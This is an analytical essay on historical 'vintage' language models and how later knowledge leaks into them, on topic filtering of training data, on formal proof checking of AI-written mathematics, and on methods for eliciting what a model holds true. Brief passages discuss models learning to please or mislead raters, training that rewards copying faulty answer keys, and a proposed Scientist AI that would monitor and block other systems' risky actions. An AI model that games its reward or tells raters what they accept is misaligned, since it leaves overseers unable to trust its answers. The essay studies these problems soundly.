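Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to block more of these routes. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, going through the corpus about 2.6 times. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They took 97.7 per cent of the text from Harvard Library's digitised books and added smaller collections, including British parliamentary debates and court proceedings.
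2. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses, editors' credits and other traces of modern handling, and discarded badly transcribed books.
3. They trained a new tokenizer on this corpus, and then the base model.
4. For finetuning, they built responses from passages in old documents. A program rejected any response with a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of words such as "the" and "this".
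5. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these responses, and people checked the results for later knowledge.
6. They used these examples to train the historical model to write questions itself. After another language model had screened the results for coherence, they had 287,860 more pairs.
7. They finetuned one copy of the base model on the small set (with 30 longer dialogues added) and another on the large set.

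This procedure keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern models still influenced which answers the team kept. A vocabulary rule also does not filter out later opinions expressed in old words. For example, "No nation has a right to rule another" would pass whenever it was written, because all its words were already in use by 1913.

Searching a corpus for late dates is not enough to keep out later text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and report that no later year appears in the corpus. But according to Luo and colleagues, an earlier model by the same developers produced the modern phrase "Digitized by Google".

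### Measuring the leaks

Luo and colleagues gave several historical models descriptions of 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 and asked what each event was and when it happened. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, graded the answers. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts answers that gave the right year and some correct information beyond the description. The higher figure counts all answers that gave such information, with or without the right year. GPT-1900 is a smaller model that the developer Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900.

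| Model | Cutoff | Recalled events before cutoff | Recalled events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, large finetuning set | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsule's corpus appears free of later information, but the model also recalled almost nothing from its own period, so its score is weak evidence about the corpus. The same problem affects the better models to a lesser degree. By the stricter standard, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2 per cent of the events from its period and about one of the 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, this suggests that its corpus describes about 16 later events. The real number may well be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents and is harder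 to recall.

Both teams also measured how poorly each model predicted descriptions of events, in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter and higher numbers mean worse predictions. TypewriterLM's base version averaged 1.235 bits for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. At those averages, the model gives a 50-letter description of a later event a probability about 360,000 times lower than one of an earlier event. A modern Llama model's score didn't rise in the same way at 1913, so the increase isn't just due to how people describe more recent events. Talkie's score rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. These averages show that the cutoffs had an effect, but a few leaked documents could easily leave them almost unchanged.

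Unlike talkie's developers, who had not published their corpus when they released the model, Luo and colleagues could trace some leaks to particular books. Information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918 leaked into one version of their model, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library's main date for a journal or other serial can be the year of its first issue, so a filter that relies on this date also accepts every later volume. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version, apparently from a congressional journal that began in 1789. The team could not find the source of another leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

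Luo and colleagues warn that their test would miss later social values, which are hard to detect because someone has to elicit the right responses and judge them. Unlike a law, a more modern attitude to servants or colonies usually can't be dated to a particular year.

Human reviewers may be unreliable at recognising genuine period text. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two literature scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten generated by TimeCapsule. The scholars attributed genuine passages to the machine 45 per cent of the time. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was an expression from the 1990s, though people used it in the nineteenth century. Two scholars are too few for a reliable error rate, but the Dickens example shows how a reviewer's sense of the period can mislead them.

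Tests can also favour the language of the period in which they were written. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday multiple-choice questions from the benchmark HellaSwag in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Part of talkie's disadvantage against its twin may therefore come from the language of the tests, although talkie's improvement on the rewritten questions was not statistically significant.

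### Tokenizers that encode the future

A tokenizer gives frequent words their own tokens and splits rare words into pieces. If a developer trains it on text up to 2025, it may reserve a single token for "COVID". A model with a 2013 cutoff that used this tokenizer would have a token for a disease nobody had heard of at the time. The token would mark the word as important, although the model could not learn from it what the disease was.

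Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, identify this as one of three ways in which later information can enter a model of scientific text. The others are the training documents and the citations between them. They trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. These models turn a document into a vector and do not write text. For each year, they went through these steps:

1. They selected papers by publication year, patents by application year, and web pages by the year in which a crawler copied them.
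2. They trained a new tokenizer on the papers and patents up to that year.
3. They trained a model with 149 million parameters from scratch on all the text up to that year.
4. They trained it further to give similar vectors to documents that lie close together in the citation network, using only citations that existed by the end of that year.

Dating a web page by when a crawler copied it is safe, because a page copied in 2013 cannot describe an event of 2014. Dating a journal volume by the year the journal was founded is unsafe, because the volume may have been published later. Developers can avoid the leak found in the 1913 model by dating each text by the latest point at which it could have changed, though they will lose some text that is genuinely old.

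The strict cutoffs reduced accuracy only slightly. On tasks such as finding related papers and patents, the 2013 model with citation training scored an average of 49.8 out of 100. The best comparison model, which had no such cutoff and more than twice as many parameters, scored 49.4. The 2025 model scored 51.3, so twelve more years of text added only 1.5 points. A historian of science loses little by using the 2013 model, but a cutoff that early would be a much bigger problem for a chatbot that must answer questions about 2025.

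### What the models can work out beyond their cutoff

If a model has no information about a later discovery and makes it anyway, it has created knowledge that was not in its training text. Levine and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. They gave vintage models a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem.

The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on web text, which includes code, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But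 a single success is weak evidence, because a model that copied the encoder and made this change in 1 per cent of its attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked the much harder question of whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. None of the historical models described here has come close to settling Hassabis's question.

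The nearest attempt of these is GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla trained through reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including blackbody radiation, radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version appears to have started from the standard GPT-1900 base model, whose training data includes some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla has since built a stricter version. Another branch of the project trained on physics texts from before 1905, by which time Max Planck had published his explanation of blackbody radiation.

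Even with a perfectly clean corpus, the choice of puzzles would reveal something about later discoveries. A physicist in 1900 faced many unexplained results and did not know which would overturn the existing theory. Identifying the right one among 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, and only someone who knows the later history can do it. A fair test would also have to include puzzles that turned out to be measurement errors.

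In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues present landmark discoveries to modern models as abstract puzzles, without the technical terms. This is much cheaper than using a historical corpus, but the models may have read the solutions in training and could recognise a famous problem even without its usual terms.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that today's language models could pass such a test. He argues that they can find patterns in data and are getting good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation. He uses general relativity as his example because there were so few observations to learn from. One was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree). A system that learns by compressing its data would barely improve its compression by explaining so small a discrepancy. This is a good reason to doubt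 that the theory would emerge from predicting old text, but it has less force against a system that also runs experiments or searches for consistent theories. Zahavy also argues from a single discovery and does not test a model trained only on text up to 1911.

### Filtering out a topic

Most language models need current information, so their developers cannot filter the training data by date, but they can remove a topic. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A search for certain terms flagged documents, and a classifier then selected which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

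The filtered models did poorly on questions about the excluded subject but showed no loss of ability elsewhere. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by finetuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as with existing methods applied after training. This is probably because those methods often leave much of the information in the network and only make it harder to reach, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

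Filtering does not stop a user from supplying the information. When given the excluded material in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, much as talkie could use example programs in a language invented sixty years after its cutoff. A developer who wants to prevent misuse therefore needs further safeguards, especially if the model can search the web.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a finer filter by removing medical content from the training data. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, but harmed other abilities less. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have.

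These experiments removed knowledge of a subject, which is easier to define than a prejudice. Some evidence also suggests that removing offensive text can backfire by making it harder to train a model not to produce such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data of small models. Up to a point, adding more made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts in the models' internal vectors. Steering the models away from toxicity then produced less toxic output for the same loss of general ability.

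### The text that remains

Filtering training data by date replaces one period's prejudices with another's. In TimeCapsule's corpus, masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian mapped the model's vectors for fifty terms about civilisation and empire, and "progress" was near "dominion", "conquest" and "empire". In a modern BERT model, it was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in design as well as in training text, and a two-dimensional map distorts the distances between vectors. Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately left these associations in place, because a model without them would be useless for studying Victorian attitudes.

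Developers who do want to remove such attitudes have to decide which ones. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes finetuning data without strong opinions, political positions or "period-inappropriate moral judgments". Whatever tool removes them, someone today has to define what counts as inappropriate to 1900, and their idea of the past then shapes the model.

A topic filter could still be useful for the hospital. The engineers could remove everything about the knee injection, train a new model, and then put all the trial reports in the prompt, including the failed ones. The model would have read no textbook that praised the injection, so it could not repeat one. It might still find traces of the doctors' opinion in the reports, for the same reasons that Christiano has doubts about hiding information. It would also have learned from the remaining medical text how to weigh evidence. If that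 text treats women's reports of pain as exaggerated, the model may discount the pain that women reported in the trials. If doctors elsewhere credit remedies for natural recoveries, the model may make the same mistake about the knee injection.

The engineers can filter out the injection only because they already suspect that something is wrong with it. A date filter works without such suspicion. By stopping at 1930, talkie's developers excluded most of the errors people have made since, including those nobody has noticed yet, but they kept earlier errors, such as many confident claims for remedies that did nothing.

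Historical models may therefore be more useful for tracing biases than for avoiding them. If researchers found a prejudice in the modern twin but not in talkie, the difference would most likely come from the training text, since the architecture and the amount of computation are the same. They would have to rule out transcription errors and, for the conversational version, Claude's ratings. A prejudice that appeared in both models would be harder to trace, because people in 1930 may have held it too.

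## Checking knowledge claims without human judgement

When a historical model makes a discovery, we can check it against what people have learned since the model's training cutoff. For a discovery that is new today, that later knowledge doesn't exist yet, so the hospital would need another way to decide whether it is true without asking the doctors. If a verifier is reliable, the source of a claim matters much less. For example, a proof about prime numbers could be valid even if the system that proposed it was trained on the worst medical textbooks.

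Verifiers differ in what people still have to supply:

| Verifier | What settles the claim | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Rules of logic | Axioms, definitions and the exact statement |
| Program tests | Running the code | The tests and the expected results |
| Forecasts | Later events | The question, the deadline and the rule for deciding what happened |
| Physical experiments | Measurements | The instruments, the outcome to measure and the analysis |

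One can score a forecast with a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the forecast probability. If an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 90 per cent has one of 0.57, so the system does best by reporting its own estimate of the probability. The hospital could ask for forecasts of the results of trials that are still running, because the doctors' opinion of the injection cannot change those results. But if it asked whether next year's guidelines will recommend the injection, it would reward the system for predicting doctors' judgements. Forecasts are also slow to score, since a claim about survival after ten years takes ten years to check.

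A person or a program has to interpret the results of an experiment. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software had identified the compounds from their X-ray patterns. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In many cases, the software had probably mistaken a disordered form of a known compound for a new one.

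### Formal proof and AlphaProof

Formal proof depends least on interpretation. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in code. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. How persuasive the proof sounds has no effect on the result, which avoids the problem of models learning to mislead human raters.

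Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. At each point in a proof, a network suggests next steps and estimates how far the proof is from complete. A search tries the most promising steps, and Lean returns what remains to be proved after each one. The network then trains on the proofs that succeed.

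However, AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. To get enough practice problems, the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove, and Lean still checks the attempt correctly.

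Mistranslation matters much more when people want the answer to a particular question, so experts translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, though it needed two to three days for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

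### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since 1742, claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that someone translates "n is the sum of p and q" as

n − p − q = 0.

When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result is never negative, so 5 − 8 is 0. If n = 100 and p = q = 101, then 100 − 101 is 0, and subtracting 101 again still gives 0. Since there are always primes larger than n, the statement has a very short proof, which Lean would rightly accept but which has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. If the translator had written p + q = n, the statement would have been as hard to prove as the conjecture itself.

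Specialists make subtler mistakes of this kind. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. After the team reviewed every translation, AI models still found mistakes in 11 of them. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had recorded 511 corrections to its translations by October 2026.

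The models also found assumptions missing from seven of the published papers, which made the printed theorems false. One theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1 because log ℓ is then zero. Browning and colleagues regard essentially all of these slips as trivial, and specialists would know what the papers meant. Still, expert readers tend to fill such gaps without noticing, a habit that formal checking exposes. However, people can make new mistakes when they translate theorems into formal language.

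A definition can also make a claim trivially true. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in which AI agents translated a proof into Lean. The paper containing the original proof shows that two expressions for an operator are equal. An early draft of the translation defined the operator as the second expression, so there was nothing left to prove. The repaired version started from the first expression and proved that it equals the second. Where the original paper and the translation disagreed, human supervisors decided which to change.

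Two teams could reduce the risk by translating a claim independently and then proving in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This would catch a mistake that only one team made, but if both overlooked how Lean subtracts, their versions could be equivalent and both wrong. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole papers, still relies on each paper's author to confirm that each formal statement has the intended meaning.

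### When the proof on paper is different

Even if the statement is right, the proof that Lean checks may not be the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They asked a chatbot to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The claim is true, but the written proof they supplied factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof did not confirm the written one.

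Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between a written proof and its Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in the code. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

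They also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). A mathematician can still confirm that a particular statement has been translated correctly, which is usually much easier than following the proof.

Five physicists recently did this for another OpenAI result, on the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. If they are right that the formalisation matches, we know the theorem is true, but perhaps nobody can explain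 why yet.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

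The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or the company's own audit found the error. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the collection, but that figure isn't an error rate, because people had read so little of the rest.

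Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found the collection's proof of it impossible to read without help from an AI system. The proof has a Lean certificate, but apparently no human had understood it the day after its release. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him, of which only one had a Lean proof.

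Later reviews have covered only parts of OpenAI's output. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool built on leading AI models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. An earlier set of ten results from August 2026 has fared better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of those results and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result that still stood. They did not reconstruct all ten proofs themselves. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 of the 372 families, mainly to collect new mathematical ideas, and left their validity for later.

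AI reviewers are a weaker safeguard than a proof checker because they may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript on a conjecture about algebraic bases. GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired the proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, also from OpenAI, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. Agreement between similar reviewers, like agreement between raters who all make the same mistake, can make a claim look better supported than it is.

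A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Errors in human-written tests

Most programs have no proof of correctness, so developers test them instead. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in real software and tests its repair automatically. Developers had already screened the benchmark's 500 problems to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as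 a particular function name. The audited problems were not a random sample, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 problems alone make up 16 per cent of it.

Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics with answers that a program can check. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Its hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A program compared models' answers with the answer key, but people had written both the problems and the key.

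If developers train a system against a faulty answer key, they reward it for repeating the key's mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 13 but the key has 12, and the system answers 13 nine times out of ten and 12 otherwise. The formula for preference training, with a reward of 1 for matching the key and β = 5, multiplies the odds of answering 12 by e⁵, or about 148. After training, the system gives the wrong answer 94 per cent of the time. Choosing between versions of the system by their score against the key has a similar effect.

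Isolated errors may do limited damage, since a system can memorise one odd answer without changing how it solves other problems. Systematic errors are worse because they follow a rule that the system can learn. If the answers to a test of medical knowledge come from guidelines that overrate treatments whose failures went unpublished, the system can learn to overrate such treatments in general.

### Looking for what a model holds true

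When no outside test exists, researchers have tried to find out what a model treats as true. If this worked, a developer could ask about the knee injection without rewarding the instrumental policy, because nobody would have to tell the model which answers were right.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and record the model's internal vectors for both. They adjust the two sets of vectors to have the same average, so that a probe can't simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimises the average of

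(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops it from giving 50 per cent to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25. The formula uses no labels, and swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true".

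Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when prompts encouraged a model to give wrong answers. This suggests that the vectors can contain a correct answer that the model does not output.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that many things besides truth have this consistency. For example, a probe could assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" whenever the question mentions a woman, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero. They prove that a probe can reach zero loss in this way using any yes-or-no property of the question. The doctors' opinion also satisfies the formula, because a doctor who believes that the injection works rejects the statement that it doesn't.

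Such a probe might exist without training finding it, so they also ran experiments. When they added random distracting words to film reviews, CCS often learned to detect those words instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn Alice's opinion. Defenders of CCS can reply that a model probably represents few properties as prominently as truth, and that further tests could tell truth apart from the others. But a model trained on human text also learns to represent what various people think, and their opinions may be among those prominent properties.

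Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together. It gives a set of labels the score

α · Σ log P(label | question, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions.

The probabilities come from the model, and α sets how much they count. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 when shown the others as examples, the logarithms add up to −0.43. Another labelling with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 would total −1.71, so the first would score higher. ICM starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes labels and repairs contradictions. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, but occasionally accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

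On tests of mathematical correctness, common misconceptions and helpfulness, models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on the benchmarks' correct labels, and better than models trained on crowd workers' labels. The team also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This reward model scored 75.0 per cent on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on human labels.

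However, ICM can only bring out ideas that already come naturally to the model. When the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, ICM predicted that person's choices no better than chance. The doctors' opinion poses the opposite problem, because it would come very naturally to the model. Labelling medical claims as "true according to the textbooks" is coherent, and the resulting labels predict each other well. ICM could therefore confidently label the injection as effective.

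*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind under less favourable conditions. Some of its datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth. Others had unequal numbers of true and false statements, or included questions without a definite answer. No method performed reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

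### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build the distinction between truth and opinion into the system from the start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. If D is the data, it would answer whether X is true by averaging over theories T:

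P(X | D) = Σ P(X | T, D) · P(T | D).

Simple theories that explain the data well get more weight. The data would include the fact that someone wrote X, but the system would not assume by default that X is true. It would have to consider why the person wrote X, and X being true is only one possible reason.

Suppose the system starts by giving the injection a 50 per cent chance of working and considers two theories about doctors equally likely. In the first, doctors judge by results, praising 90 per cent of treatments that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. In the second, they mistake natural recovery for the effect of treatment and praise 90 per cent of treatments, whether or not they work. If doctors praise the injection, the chance that it works rises to 64 per cent. It would have risen to 90 per cent under the first theory alone. If the system then learns of many useless remedies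 that doctors once praised, the second theory might become 90 per cent likely, and the chance that the injection works would fall to 54 per cent. The system would no longer treat the doctors' praise as strong evidence, but it would not have discovered that the injection is useless.

The 2025 proposal describes a plan for a Scientist AI but does not report training one. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. Researchers had already built one possible component on a small scale. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), Hu, Jain and colleagues trained language models to sample lines of reasoning in proportion to how probable they are, instead of concentrating on the one with the highest reward. This task is much narrower than weighing theories about the whole world.

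Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible theories, so a network would have to approximate it, and the approximation might fail on unfamiliar questions. People would also have to choose the language in which the system expresses theories, and that choice affects which theories count as simple. Choosing a universal computer for Solomonoff induction poses the same difficulty.

It is also unclear how to ensure that the variable labelled "X is true" represents truth. If developers fix its meaning with examples that people have judged true, the system could learn that it means "a careful person would accept X", which would be the instrumental policy again. Developers could instead use mathematical theorems and direct measurements as examples, but the system would still have to apply that meaning correctly to medicine.

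Others may doubt that a system without goals would stay that way in use. Someone could repeatedly ask which action would most probably achieve a goal and carry out each answer. This would make the Scientist AI part of an agent. Companies that want systems to act for them would have a commercial reason to do this. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI to estimate the risk that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

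### Claims without a verifier

No experiment can settle whether a month of extra life is worth three months of pain. Researchers can measure how long patients live and how much pain they feel, and ask them in a survey what they would choose. A proof checker can show that a recommendation follows from stated priorities, but none of these methods shows that the priorities are right.

The role of human input here depends on a philosophical dispute. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, people's opinions about values may be biased evidence of them, much like doctors' opinions about the injection, but there is no agreed test that could do what the unpublished trials did. If values instead depend on what people care about, a system that excluded information about people would have nothing left to discover. One could ask what people would want if they were better informed and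 had more time to think. Part of that question is factual, but somebody must decide what information and reflection count.

A coherence check can reveal when a model answers "no" both to withdrawing the injection and to continuing it. But a view that values only length of life and one that values only freedom from pain can each be fully coherent, so CCS and ICM give no basis for choosing between them.

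Questions about particular past events may also lack a verifier if the evidence is gone. The hospital might want to know whether an injection helped one patient who recovered in 1974. Even a perfect trial measures average effects, so it cannot show what would have happened to that patient without the injection.

Somebody also has to choose which claims to verify. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while the better-known question concerns a fluid without one. The proof can be correct and still leave that question open. Some questions in the 722 manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them rather than anyone at OpenAI, Infobae reports. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at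 MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how the published results were selected.

A model that chooses its own questions may favor topics that are prominent in its training text. This could preserve a bias even if every answer were correct. Suppose the hospital has money for 100 trials and runs 90 of them on conditions that mainly affect men, because the medical literature discusses those conditions more. Even if each trial were flawless, the hospital would know much less about how to treat women than men.
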